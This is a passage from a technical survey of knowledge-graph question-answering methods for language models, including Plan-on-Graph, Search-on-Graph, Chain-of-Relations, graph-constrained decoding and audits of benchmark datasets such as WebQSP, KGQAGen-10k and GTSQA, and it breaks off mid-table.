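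*Plan-on-Graph* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent return to candidates it had passed over. The paper explains the design with the question "Which of Taylor Swift's songs has won American Music Awards?", whose answer in the graph is "Blank Space". An agent with a fixed width of three might keep "The Joker And The Queen", "Shake It Off" and "Cruel Summer", because the triples that link Swift to these songs contain nothing about awards. None of the three leads to the right award, so the agent stops searching and guesses "Love Story" from memory.

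Plan-on-Graph starts by having the model break the question into sub-goals:

- Find the songs of Taylor Swift.
- Find the awards these songs have won.
- Identify the song with an American Music Award.

The agent then explores relations and entities much as Think-on-Graph does, but the model can keep as many as it rates as relevant. After each round, the agent updates a memory that holds the portion of the graph retrieved so far, the reasoning paths, and a note on the information it has for each sub-goal.

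If the evidence is not sufficient, the model considers whether the agent should extend the current paths or go back, a step that Chen and colleagues call reflection. In the example, the notes list songs but no matching award, so the model picks more songs from the candidates in memory, including "Blank Space", and the search continues from there.

On CWQ, Plan-on-Graph scored 63.2% with GPT-3.5 and 75.0% with GPT-4, compared with 57.1% and 67.6% for Think-on-Graph. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time. With GPT-3.5, accuracy on CWQ fell to 58.9% without memory, 59.4% without reflection and 60.1% without sub-goals. Going back to a fixed width lowered it least, to 61.3%, which suggests that a narrow beam does less harm when the agent can return to what it dropped.

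The agent went back in 24% of CWQ questions and answered 48% of those correctly, or about 11.5% of all questions. Removing reflection lowered the score by only 3.8 points, so the agent would probably have answered many of these questions correctly without going back.

Plan-on-Graph was also more efficient than Think-on-Graph in Chen and colleagues' tests. On CWQ, the average number of calls fell from 22.6 to 13.3 and the time per question from 96.5 to 23.3 seconds. Input tokens per question fell only slightly, from 8,183 to 7,803, but output tokens fell from 1,486 to 353. Think-on-Graph requires the model to give a numerical score for each choice, while Plan-on-Graph requires only a list of names.

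The figure of 22.6 calls for Think-on-Graph is well above the 14.3 in its original paper, and above the maximum of 22 for a depth of three. Chen and colleagues set the depth to four, which raises the maximum to 29. The reduction in calls that a paper reports relative to Think-on-Graph therefore depends on the Think-on-Graph settings its researchers chose.

When a relation leads to many entities, Plan-on-Graph still uses a small similarity model to shorten the list before the language model receives it. Paths-over-Graph is a different method, although both papers use the abbreviation PoG. It starts by extracting the part of the graph around all the topic entities and looks for long paths that connect them. It then prunes whole paths instead of single steps.

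### Search-on-Graph: one tool and a full history

Search-on-Graph (Sun, Mo and colleagues) gives the language model a single tool, a search function that returns an entity's direct neighbours. The method has no beam, separate plan or scoring step. For each search, the model specifies the entity and the direction, outgoing or incoming, and can name the relations it wants. It keeps calling the tool until it is ready to answer. Every call includes the full history of the search.

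For the Van Gogh question, the search goes as follows:

1. The model requests Van Gogh's outgoing relations and gets a table that includes his place of birth, Zundert.
2. It requests Zundert's relations and finds that the Netherlands contains the town.
3. It requests the relations of the Netherlands. Because the country has more than 50 neighbours, the tool returns only the names of the relations, such as "form of government", "official language" and "capital".
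4. It requests the "capital" relation of the Netherlands and gets Amsterdam.

With the final answer, this takes five calls for a three-hop question.

The history helps at steps like the second one. "Contained by" has little to do with the wording of the question, but it is an obvious choice when the history shows that the model has just found a birthplace and the country is still missing. Sun, Mo and colleagues criticise Think-on-Graph for scoring relations against the original question alone, ignoring the path that led to the current entity.

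Showing the relation names first adds a turn but reduces the amount of text the model has to read. Sun, Mo and colleagues tested this on a sample of SimpleQuestions with Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The average number of turns rose from 3.05 to 3.93, but the total number of tokens fell from 7,982 to 5,623. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 78.0%, perhaps because the model had less irrelevant text to sort through.

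Some lists remain long even for a single relation, so the tool returns only the first 1,000 rows of any result, regardless of their relevance. Sun, Mo and colleagues consider this limit high enough for most cases, but it could cut off the answer to a question about the largest or earliest item in a longer list.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six test sets. The first three columns of results use GPT-4o. The last column gives the best score among the other methods in the paper. Most of these scores come from the methods' own papers, and many were obtained with GPT-4.

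| Test set | Graph | GPT-4o alone | Think-on-Graph | Search-on-Graph | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Freebase | 34.3 | 57.2 | 84.8 | 76.5 |
| WebQSP | Freebase | 68.4 | 80.2 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| CWQ | Freebase | 51.7 | 48.9 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 35.3 | 65.5 | 86.9 | 84.7 |
| QALD-9 | Wikidata | 66.7 | 58.9 | 79.4 | 66.7 |
| QALD-10 | Wikidata | 45.3 | 45.2 | 74.4 | 63.1 |

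Search-on-Graph had the best score on five of the six datasets. Its lead was large on the two Wikidata datasets but tiny on WebQSP. On QALD-9, the best method other than Search-on-Graph was GPT-4o without a graph.

GPT-4o did worse with Think-on-Graph than with no graph on CWQ and QALD-9, and its 48.9% on CWQ is far below the score in the original Think-on-Graph paper. Sun, Mo and colleagues attribute the low scores to GPT-4o, which they say reasons less well than GPT-4 on complex tasks. Differences in how they ran the method could also have contributed. The same model did well with Search-on-Graph, so the comparison shows that the agent's design matters a great deal.

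Search-on-Graph also works with open models. The largest Qwen3 model in the tests, with 235 billion parameters, scored 77.1% on CWQ, two points above GPT-4o. The smallest, with 4 billion, scored 56.1% on CWQ but reached 69.4% on QALD-10, more than any earlier method in the comparison.

The cost figures are mixed. They are averages per question with GPT-4o, with Think-on-Graph on the left of each arrow and Search-on-Graph on the right:

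| Test set | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 8.4 → 3.9 | 8,569 → 22,252 | 902 → 238 | 31.4 → 16.1 |
| CWQ | 11.4 → 5.2 | 11,204 → 54,589 | 1,323 → 398 | 55.5 → 77.0 |
| GrailQA | 5.6 → 3.0 | 4,194 → 14,952 | 675 → 140 | 20.0 → 6.5 |

Search-on-Graph made at least 46% fewer calls than Think-on-Graph on each test set, which is the saving the paper emphasises, and it generated far fewer tokens. But it read 2.6 to 4.9 times as many tokens because it resends its history with every call. The increase was largest on CWQ, where the searches were longest, and Search-on-Graph was also slower than Think-on-Graph there.

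Search-on-Graph made fewer calls than Think-on-Graph but would still cost more. GPT-4o's output tokens were priced at four times its input tokens. At that ratio, Search-on-Graph would cost about 1.9 times as much as Think-on-Graph on WebQSP and 3.4 times as much on CWQ. A discount for repeated input would narrow the gap.

The model also decides for itself when to stop, and it can stop too early, before it has found all the facts it needs.

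### Chain-of-Relations: relations first, entities last

Liu, Zhou and Wang avoid choosing between entities until the end of the search. Their agent builds a chain of relations and leaves the entities in between open. If the Oscar question asks only for American directors, the chain is:

Best Actor Oscar → *award winner* → *worked with*

A formal query follows this chain through all 97 winners at once and returns every director it reaches. The model then applies the remaining condition by picking out the Americans.

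The chain resembles the relation plans in Reasoning on Graphs, but that method generates its plan from the question alone. Chain-of-Relations looks up which relations can actually continue the current chain, and the model picks up to three. The agent puts the resulting chains on a stack with the best one on top. The model then judges whether the current chain is complete, wrong or partly right:

- If the chain is complete, the agent stops and answers.
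- If it is wrong, the agent goes back to another chain on the stack.
- If it is partly right and the candidates probably include the answer, the agent filters them.
- If it is partly right but the candidates are not yet the right kind of thing, the agent extends the chain.

This design also helps when an entity has no name. In Liu, Zhou and Wang's example, the actor Adrien Brody appears in the graph only as the code m.0f4vbz. An agent that asks a model to score entities might drop the code as meaningless and so lose every director who worked with Brody. A query that follows relations can pass through the entity without its name.

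Liu, Zhou and Wang ran Think-on-Graph, Plan-on-Graph and their own agent with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The table gives F1 scores and the average number of tokens per question, calculated from the paper's token totals and the sizes of the test sets.

| Method | WebQSP F1 | Tokens | CWQ F1 | Tokens | QALD-10 F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 7,100 | 41.2 | 17,700 | 47.1 | 9,200 |
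| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 6,900 | 42.2 | 32,100 | 63.9 | 17,200 |
| Chain-of-Relations | 74.9 | 5,300 | 52.1 | 15,700 | 66.8 | 5,700 |

Chain-of-Relations had the highest F1 and used the fewest tokens on all three test sets. It averaged 4.0 calls on WebQSP, 11.2 on CWQ and 4.8 on QALD-10. Its recall on WebQSP was 75.6%, compared with 55.0% for Think-on-Graph, which fits the idea that early pruning had been discarding correct answers. It found at least one correct answer for 83.8% of questions on WebQSP and 60.3% on CWQ. The paper labels this score Hits@1, but it counts a match anywhere in the output.

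The advantage was smaller on Wikidata. When Liu, Zhou and Wang repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V3.1, Plan-on-Graph found a correct answer slightly more often on QALD-10, in 68.5% of cases against 68.3%. They suggest this is because Wikidata has fewer unnamed entities.

Chen and colleagues found that Plan-on-Graph used 16% fewer tokens than Think-on-Graph on CWQ, but in these tests it used 82% more. The two groups used different language models. Plan-on-Graph doesn't limit how many candidates the model can keep and lets it return to earlier ones, so its token use may depend heavily on which model is used.

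Most of the improvement in Chain-of-Relations came from its final filtering step. Without it, the share of CWQ questions answered correctly fell from 60.3% to 48.2%, close to Plan-on-Graph's 48.8%. Removing backtracking lowered the share only to 57.2%. Raising the maximum number of hops from three to four improved results, but raising it to five lowered the score to 58.4% because the agent followed more irrelevant branches.

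The filter's weakness is that the agent doesn't look up the directors' nationalities in the graph, so the model has to judge from memory who is American. Liu, Zhou and Wang acknowledge that this can conflict with the facts in the graph. They also report that Chain-of-Relations completed a search and answered from the entities it found, instead of falling back on memory, for 77.0% of CWQ questions, compared with 30.3% for Think-on-Graph. Both rates include wrong answers, as well as answers where the model relied on memory for the final filtering.

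### Leaving the reading to a cheaper model

Chain-of-Relations saves tokens by making fewer choices between entities. Terrenzi and Ayvaz keep the choices but give most of them to a cheaper model. They argue that picking the relation that fits a question is often too easy to justify the price of a large language model. In their agent, the large model plans the search and requests information through four tools. Within the tools, the cheaper decision model reads the long lists and makes choices such as which relation fits or whether a row meets a condition. The large model receives only a short summary of each result.

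Think-on-Graph's score on WebQSP fell by about ten points when it used a small model for pruning, but that model could only compare the wording of two texts. Terrenzi and Ayvaz use a decision model that takes the context into account. On four Freebase test sets, their agent performed about as well as Search-on-Graph, and the agent's large model read four to six times fewer tokens. That figure excludes the tokens the decision model reads, so the total saving depends on how much compute the decision model uses.

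## Can a model be prevented from stating a path the graph does not contain?

Agents such as Think-on-Graph pick each step from a list of relations that the graph has, and reading these lists takes much of their compute. RoG avoids this because its model writes a whole plan of relations before a program searches the graph. Nothing constrains the model while it writes, so it can plan with relations that the graph does not have, such as "country of birth" in the Van Gogh example. Luo and colleagues called the plans faithful because the model had learned to write them from real paths, but they pointed out the lack of constraint in a later conference talk.

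### What the 33% error figure counts

In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo and colleagues report that 33% of RoG's reasoning on graphs consists of hallucination errors. The number comes from an error analysis by Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *FiDeLiS*. They took the reasoning paths that RoG generated for WebQSP and calculated a validity ratio:

validity ratio = steps that exist in the graph / all steps in the generated paths

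A step is one relation together with the entity it leads to. In total, 67% of steps existed in the graph and were correctly formatted. The other 33% either did not exist in the graph or had a format error, so that figure includes malformed text as well as invented facts. Both percentages are shares of steps, not of questions or answers.

It also can't describe the paths RoG's reader receives, because a search program copies those from the graph. The invalid steps must be in text the model wrote itself.

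The share of valid steps does not determine the share of valid paths. If each step had a 67% chance of being valid, independently of the others, only 45% of two-step paths would be entirely valid. In practice, errors may cluster in a few paths.

In a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro (2026) counted whole plans instead. She or he ran RoG on 1,462 WebQSP questions, and 16% of its 4,340 plans matched no path in the graph. All of the plans failed this way for only 2% of the questions. When a plan matches no path, RoG therefore usually loses one of its three attempts, and the model can still answer from the other two.

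### Blocking every token that would leave the graph

Graph-constrained reasoning, or GCR, rules out such errors while the model is generating a path. It prepares for each question in three steps:

1. A program collects every path of up to two hops from the topic entities.
2. It writes each path as text and splits the text into the model's tokens.
3. It stores the token sequences in a prefix tree, where sequences that begin in the same way share a branch until they differ.

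Faico uses a prefix tree too, but only for the names of single relations. GCR's tree contains whole paths, including the entities.

One of the WebQSP questions is "Where is JaMarcus Russell from?", about an American football player. Suppose that the graph held only three paths from Russell:

- JaMarcus Russell → place of birth → Mobile
- JaMarcus Russell → place of birth → Mobile → contained by → Alabama
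- JaMarcus Russell → profession → Athlete

The tree would look like this:

```
JaMarcus Russell →
├── place of birth → Mobile
│                    ├── (end of path)
│                    └── → contained by → Alabama (end of path)
└── profession → Athlete (end of path)
```

While the model generates a path, the program follows its progress through the tree and blocks every token that would leave it. Luo and colleagues write the probability of a path w and an answer a as

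P(a, w | q) = P(a | q, w) · ∏ P(wᵢ | q, w₁…wᵢ₋₁) · C(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

The product runs over the tokens of the path. C is 1 if the tokens up to and including wᵢ begin at least one stored path, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model has written "JaMarcus Russell → place of birth →" and assigns "Tampa" a probability of 0.6 and "Mobile" 0.3. Multiplying by C leaves 0 for "Tampa" and 0.3 for "Mobile", so the model must continue with "Mobile". The model still makes the earlier choice between "place of birth" and "profession", because the tree allows both.

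GCR generates ten paths at once by beam search. This takes a single call to the model, unlike in Think-on-Graph, because beam search compares token probabilities that the model computes anyway. The model proposes an answer after each path. A general model, such as ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, then reads the paths and proposed answers and writes the final answer. With twenty paths instead of ten, GCR found more of the correct answers on WebQSP, but the added noise lowered F1.

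The program needs the token probabilities of the model that writes the paths, so in practice that model must be open. Luo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on about 210,000 examples built from shortest paths. The general model can be closed because it only reads text. It mainly removes wrong answers. When the researchers kept all ten proposed answers without the general model, precision on CWQ dropped from 61.1% to 32.8%, while recall dropped only from 66.6% to 64.3%.

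### Correct answers with invented paths

To measure the constraint's effect, Luo and colleagues ran the same trained model with and without the tree. For each version, they calculated the share of correctly answered questions for which the generated path exists in the graph.

With the tree, the share was 100% on both WebQSP and CWQ. The program blocks all other paths, so this mainly confirms that the software works. The result without the tree is more informative. On CWQ, the share fell to 48.1% while the hit rate stayed almost the same. More than half of the correct answers came with a path that does not exist in the graph, even though the model had been trained on real ones. On WebQSP, removing the tree lowered both the share and the hit rate.

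On the Russell question, for example, the model without the tree wrote that Russell's place of birth was Tampa and then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct. The answer can't have followed from the path. The model probably knew it from training and wrote the path separately, as plausible text. A test that scores only answers would count this as a success, so answer accuracy is a poor measure of whether the stated reasoning is true.

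In another case, the constraint also corrected the answer. When the question was who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the model without the tree generated a path with an invented child and the wrong woman as the child's other parent. With the tree, the path went from Ferguson to his son Thomas and then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali, which is the right answer. However, this path shows only that the two have a child together, and the tree does not check the inference that they are married.

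### What "zero hallucination" covers

Luo and colleagues claim "zero reasoning hallucination" for GCR, by which they mean only that every path the model generates is in the graph. The claim holds in this sense. Dell'Oro checked 14,620 paths from GCR and found all of them in the graph.

But only 67% of them were correct, meaning they contained a shortest path from the topic entity to an answer. This is a strict test, since a longer path can also be good evidence. For 95% of the questions, at least one of the ten paths passed it.

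A path can exist in the graph and still not answer the question. In one WebQSP example, the question was which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented. GCR generated a path from Bligh through a government position to Queensland, where she held that position, and answered "Queensland". The correct answer is the electoral district of South Brisbane.

Luo and colleagues gave the tree to models without special training, and this test shows most clearly how much the choice of path matters. ChatGPT wrote the final answers each time, and the table shows hit rates on WebQSP.

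| Model that generated the paths | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| None (ChatGPT alone) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 38.5 |
| Qwen2 0.5B, trained | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 92.7 |

The constraint ensured that the untrained models wrote only paths that exist in the graph, yet ChatGPT did much worse with those paths than with no graph at all. Training makes the paths relevant, and a trained model with half a billion parameters was far more useful than an untrained one 140 times its size.

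The tree also has no branch for "there is no suitable path", so if the graph lacks the needed fact, the model still has to complete one of the stored paths. For example, one question asked who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*. The graph did not contain the actor, and the system answered "Ken Barlow".

Sui and colleagues try to ensure that each step is relevant as well as present in the graph. In FiDeLiS, a language model picks each step from candidates in the graph, as in Think-on-Graph, so it can't choose a step the graph doesn't contain. The model also turns the question into a statement and checks whether the new step follows from the earlier ones and whether the path is now enough to deduce the statement. If the path is enough, the search stops.

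One example question asks for the form of government of the country that uses the Iranian rial. Think-on-Graph went from the currency to Iran to "Islamic republic", but then took one more step, to countries with that form of government, and answered "Iran". Every step was in the graph. FiDeLiS stopped before the last step and named three of the five accepted answers. With GPT-3.5, replacing FiDeLiS's checks with Think-on-Graph's test for sufficient evidence lowered Hits@1 from 79.3% to 74.1% on WebQSP and from 63.1% to 57.2% on CWQ. The checks help, but they are judgements by a language model, so they can't provide guarantees as a prefix tree can.

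GCR's guarantee also does not cover the final answer. The model proposes its answers without the constraint, and the general model can ignore the paths. Dell'Oro tested this by changing the answers in the graph. In the most extreme version, strings of eight random-looking characters replaced the names of the answer entities everywhere. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, still gave the original answer to 21% of the questions. The full GPT-4.1 did so for 17% of a sample of 86. These answers very probably came from memory. A model has some reason to distrust a path that ends in a meaningless string, but the rates were still 10% and 13% with more plausible names that differed only slightly from the old ones.

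### What it costs to build the tree

Luo and colleagues say that the tree lets a model explore the graph in constant time. This is true of looking up a token. The program moves one step down the tree for each token, whether the tree holds a hundred paths or a million, so the time to follow a path depends only on the path's length. (The bound in the paper, O(|W|), is confusing because W is also its symbol for the set of collected paths, and that set does grow.)

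Building the tree is another matter. If entities have E connections on average and paths can be up to L hops long, the search takes time of the order

E^L

and the memory needed grows at the same rate, multiplied by the number of tokens per path. With 50 connections per entity, going from two hops to four raises the number of paths from 2,500 to 6.25 million.

The measured growth was much slower. For the topic entities in WebQSP, the search took an average of 0.013 seconds at two hops and 0.022 seconds at three, while the stored tree grew from 0.5 to 2.5 megabytes. These averages probably understate the difficulty of the task on a full graph, because the paper's experiments use a reduced version of Freebase with 8.3 million triples for 2.6 million entities, or about three per entity. The averages also obscure the few entities with thousands of connections, which are also hard for agents.

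Preparation, including entity linking, took 0.28 seconds per question, most of it spent splitting the paths into tokens and assembling the tree. An operator could avoid this delay by building trees in advance for popular entities, as Luo and colleagues suggest. But the operator would have to rebuild them whenever the graph changes, or the guarantee would apply to an old version of the graph.

Luo and colleagues chose two hops for their main experiments. On WebQSP, results were best at two hops and got worse at three and four, as the tree filled with irrelevant paths. However, WebQSP questions need at most two hops, so the test could show only the disadvantages of a deeper tree.

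For the Van Gogh question, a two-hop tree would contain the path through Zundert to the Netherlands but not the last step to Amsterdam, so the general model would have to supply the capital from memory. In Freebase, two hops can cover as little as one fact, because a fact with an extra node, such as Anna Bligh's government position, uses both. GCR scores lower on questions that need three or more hops. Luo and colleagues propose splitting such questions into shorter ones, each with its own small tree.

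### Decoding on Graphs: a constraint that grows with the chain

Another way around the hop limit is to decide which triples to permit as the model goes along. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding on Graphs*, require the model to produce what they call a well-formed chain. It has two properties:

- Every triple in the chain exists in the graph.
- Every triple contains a topic entity or an entity from an earlier triple in the chain.

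At the start, the program permits only the triples that contain a topic entity. After the model generates a triple (e, r, e′), the program adds all triples that contain e or e′:

permitted ← permitted ∪ { triples in G that contain e or e′ }

For the Van Gogh question, the model first picks the triple for his birthplace, Zundert, from the painter's triples. The program then adds the triples of Zundert and, after the next step, those of the Netherlands, including the one for Amsterdam. If each entity had 50 connections, the program would have permitted about 150 triples by then, compared with the 125,000 paths in a full three-hop tree. The chain can also branch, since a new triple may start from any entity the model has already visited.

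Within each triple, the constraint works much as in GCR. A prefix tree holds the permitted triples, and the program gives zero probability to any token that would not continue one of them by setting its score to minus infinity. Between triples, the model writes freely and can comment on what it has found, start another triple or give its answer. The method requires an open model, instructions and three worked examples, but no training.

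Li and colleagues compared it with the same prompt without the constraint, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of their test sets, 2WikiMultihop, marks the correct triples for many of its questions. Without the constraint, between 11% and 20% of the triples the models wrote broke one of the two rules, and with it, none did. But the chains still differed from the correct ones. On questions with more than two hops, the constraint raised the F1 score between the generated and correct triples from 66.8% to 79.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 68.1% to 68.8% for Gemma 2 9B.

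A path's presence in the graph is also weaker evidence that it is correct on this test set than on Freebase. Li and colleagues used a language model to extract the graphs from short passages of text, and the constraint allows any path that results from an extraction error.

Accuracy improved by 0.5 to 3.4 points across the three models and three test sets when the model followed a single chain. This fits GCR's finding that a constraint changes the stated path more than the answer. The choice of facts made a bigger difference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CWQ, and its last two columns are for a version that follows two chains in parallel.

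| Model | No constraint | Constraint | Constraint and GNN-RAG's retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.1 | 76.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.5 | 72.6 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.4 | 73.7 | 84.4 |

The GNN-RAG retriever, which had learned from CWQ's training questions, gave the model a small selection of paths instead of the larger graph. This added 7.5 to 10.7 points compared with using the constraint alone. On WebQSP, the same retriever made the results slightly worse.

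All of these scores are higher than they would be on the full test sets, because Li and colleagues removed the questions whose answers were missing from their graphs. This left 2,617 of the 3,531 CWQ questions.

The method's reach is also limited. The permitted triples are only a small part of the graph, but the prompt contains the whole graph so that the model can plan ahead. A four-hop neighbourhood in Freebase is far too large to include, so Li and colleagues cut each CWQ graph to the 120 triples most similar to the question. This brings back the weakness of dense triple retrieval.

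Showing the model only the permitted triples at each step lowered accuracy on CWQ slightly for Llama and Gemma and more for Qwen, from 73.7% to 68.5%. It was also slower, because the prompt changed after every triple and the model could not reuse its earlier computations. Even with the whole graph in the prompt, the method is slower than ordinary step-by-step generation, because the program has to update the permitted triples each time the chain grows.

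## How often do these systems find the facts they need?

A system that answers the Van Gogh question with "Amsterdam" scores a hit even if it didn't retrieve the triples that lead there through Zundert. To measure how often systems retrieve the right facts, researchers need questions labeled with their supporting triples, the facts in the graph that together justify the answer. WebQSP and CWQ provide answers and formal queries but no such labels, and many of their answers are wrong.

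### An audit of the older test sets

In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reviewed samples from 16 test sets by hand. They drew 100 questions at random from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and 60 from most of the others. Two annotators who knew the field reviewed each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the reference answer was true, whether the question was clear and, where the test set included a formal query, whether the query matched the question.

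They judged only 52% of the WebQSP items and 49.3% of the CWQ items correct, with an average of 57% across all the test sets. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be from about 42% to 62% for WebQSP and from 44% to 55% for CWQ. The table gives an example of each kind of fault.

| Fault | Question | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? | The reference answer is 1984, the year of his debut. He returned in 1995. |
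| Outdated answer | Who is the president of Peru now? | The reference answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. |
| Incomplete answer | What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene? | The reference answer names one species out of many. |
| Ambiguous question | What does George Wilson do for a living? | Several athletes and two fictional characters have this name. |
| Too easy | What is the area code of Berlin? | One lookup answers it. |
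| Unanswerable | What to do today in Atlanta with kids? | The answer is a matter of opinion. |

CWQ builds on WebQSP's queries, so it has their faults as well as new ones. One CWQ question asks for the time zone of the place "where the time zone is Central Western", but its reference answers are three forms of government.

Systems score above 90% on WebQSP even though half its items are faulty, because many of the faults do not prevent a match. A system that searches an old copy of Freebase will find Humala and get credit, while a model that names the current president will not. If a reference list is incomplete, a system still scores a hit by matching one answer on it. A high score on WebQSP therefore shows, in part, that a system reproduces what Freebase contained when its updates stopped.

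A dataset with correct reference answers can still be a poor test of retrieval. FreeBaseQA, a set of trivia questions, scored highest in the audit, at 98.7%, but GPT-4o answered 90.4% of its questions correctly without a graph.

Systems in different papers also search different parts of the graph. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, point out that many methods need too much computation to run on all of Freebase, so researchers give them a smaller graph for each question. Many papers reuse the graphs from the RoG experiments, which start from everything within two hops of the topic entities, although some CWQ questions need four hops. Scores on these small graphs are not comparable with those of agents that search the full database, and papers often leave out which graphs they used.

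### KGQAGen-10k

Zhang and colleagues also built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, which has 10,787 questions about Wikidata. For each question, a program starts from the subject of an important Wikipedia article and collects about 15 of its neighbours. GPT-4.1 judges whether these facts are enough for a question of at least two hops. If they aren't, GPT-4.1 names entities to explore, and the program adds some of their neighbours. Once there are enough facts, GPT-4.1 writes the question, the answers, a list of supporting triples and a SPARQL query. The program runs the query on Wikidata and compares the results with the proposed answers. If the query fails, a smaller model can revise it up to three times.

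In a hand check of 300 questions, 289 (96.3%) were correct. Most of the other 11 contained invented or incomplete facts. One asked for the architect of Costa Rica's national stadium who had also won elections, and the reference answer was a politician who designed no stadium. Zhang and colleagues explain that the automatic check accepted any question whose query results overlapped with the proposed answers, so a loosely related query could pass.

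Because the supporting triples are known, researchers can give them to a model directly and measure how well it does with perfect retrieval. GPT-4o answered 54.2% of the test questions correctly on its own and 84.9% with the supporting triples. GCR, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, all using GPT-4o, scored between 59.0% and 60.2%, so they gained at most 6 of the 31 points that perfect retrieval would have added. RoG, which used the much weaker Llama 2 7B, scored 27.3%. With the supporting triples, Llama 2 7B scored 73.8%, well ahead of GPT-4.1 without them (57.0%).

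These results suggest that retrieval was the main weakness, but the test also had flaws. Cattaneo and colleagues, who built a competing test set, found that the experiments had started each search at the entity from which the program generated the question. In 70.8% of the test questions, that entity is one of the answers. For example, one model question asks which astronomy journal followed *Zeitschrift für Astrophysik*, and the answer is *Astronomy and Astrophysics*. A search that starts there has already reached the answer. This could raise a system's score, or lower it if the system rules out the starting entity as an answer. Either way, the score is a poor measure of how well the system gets from the question to the answer.

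Cattaneo and colleagues also found that 9.4% of the test questions contain their own answer. One asks for a kind of "city or town" that means the same as the English word "city", and the answer is "city". The hand check had flagged only two such questions in 300.

The figure of about 60% is also out of date. In *UltRAG*, Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues (2026) tested graph methods on KGQAGen-10k with GPT-5, which had a hit rate of 68.0% on its own. The older graph methods ranged from 81.0% for Think-on-Graph to 89.8% for SubgraphRAG. The better language model accounts for only some of the improvement. The researchers also made sure that each question's graph contained the supporting triples, which makes retrieval easier.

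### GTSQA: questions with verified evidence

The test set that Cattaneo and colleagues built is GTSQA, short for Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Question Answering. Its questions come from a reduced version of Wikidata with 2.5 million entities. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program samples a connected piece of the graph, usually 20 to 100 triples.
2. GPT-4.1 writes a question that requires a set number of these triples, six at most. It also lists the triples, the topic entities and the answer, and writes a SPARQL query.
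3. The program executes the query on a copy of Wikidata from July 2025. It discards the question if the results do not include the answer, or if the query does not make use of every listed triple and topic entity.
4. A different language model rewrites the question in more natural words.

Only 10% to 25% of the drafts survive. The result is 30,477 training questions and 1,622 test questions.

A listed triple can be true but unnecessary for answering the question. One example is "Which musical instrument is played by both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish?" Geffen's child plays the guitar and piano and sings, but the graph lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so a system could ignore Geffen and still get the right answer. The program finds such questions by removing topic entities from the query and checking whether the answers change. The test set contains no such questions,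 so each test question requires all of its topic entities and supporting triples.

As a last check, GPT-4o-mini had to answer each test question correctly twice when given the supporting triples. Only 8 of 1,630 candidates failed. So if a capable model gets a GTSQA question wrong, it probably did not receive the right facts.

Three people from outside the project then reviewed 150 test questions, with two reviewers per question. Both reviewers found the wording acceptable for 92.0% of the questions, the meaning clear enough for 92.7%, and the query at least mostly faithful to the question for 92.0%. No question received the worst rating from both reviewers on any of these points.

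GTSQA's questions are harder than those in WebQSP, none of which needs more than two hops. In GTSQA, 30.8% of the test questions need at least three, and about 70% mention two or more topic entities. GTSQA also tests whether trained methods generalize to new kinds of questions. About 37% of the test questions involve a relation that is absent from the training questions, and 47% have a new structure, meaning the number of topic entities, the number of hops and the way the paths join.

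The test gives systems the correct topic entities, so it does not measure entity linking. It also has no questions that require counting or excluding anything. Because language models wrote the questions, a method trained on them might learn the models' phrasing habits. Cattaneo and colleagues checked for this using Mintaka, a set of human-written questions. At least for SubgraphRAG, training only on GTSQA worked nearly as well as training on Mintaka itself, with hit rates on Mintaka of 85.8% and 86.1%. GPT-5-mini, which wrote the answers in both cases, scored 79.1% without a graph.

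### One question, five methods

With the supporting triples known, recall and precision can be computed for the retrieved facts as well as for the answers:

recall = supporting triples retrieved / all supporting triples

precision = supporting triples retrieved / all triples retrieved

Some papers call this recall evidence coverage.

One GTSQA question asks who wrote the lyrics of the national anthem of the country where the Nauru reed warbler lives. It takes three hops:

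Nauru reed warbler → *endemic to* → Nauru → *anthem* → Nauru Bwiema → *lyrics by* → Margaret Hendrie

On its own, GPT-5-mini identified the country and the anthem but named a former president, Hammer DeRoburt, as the lyricist. The table shows the results when it received facts from each of the five methods.

| Method | Supporting triples found | Triples retrieved | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
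| SubgraphRAG | 3 of 3 | 200 | Yes |
| Think-on-Graph | 3 of 3 | 28 | Yes |
| GCR | 2 of 3 | 5 | No |
| Plan-on-Graph | 1 of 3 | 1 | No |
| RoG | 0 of 3 | 0 | No |

The three failures have different causes. GCR followed the right path but had to stop at the anthem because it could search only two hops. Plan-on-Graph found that the bird lives in Nauru but stopped without looking up the anthem. Its precision was 100% and its recall was 33%. RoG's training data did not include the relation "endemic to", so it planned with similar relations from its training, such as "country of origin", and with "native bird", a relation that does not exist. None of its plans matched a path from the warbler, so it retrieved nothing.

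### Results with the same reader

Cattaneo and colleagues ran the five methods on the whole test set, with GPT-5-mini writing the final answer each time. The trained methods had learned from GTSQA's training questions. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

| Method | Hit rate | Recall of supporting triples | Precision | Triples retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
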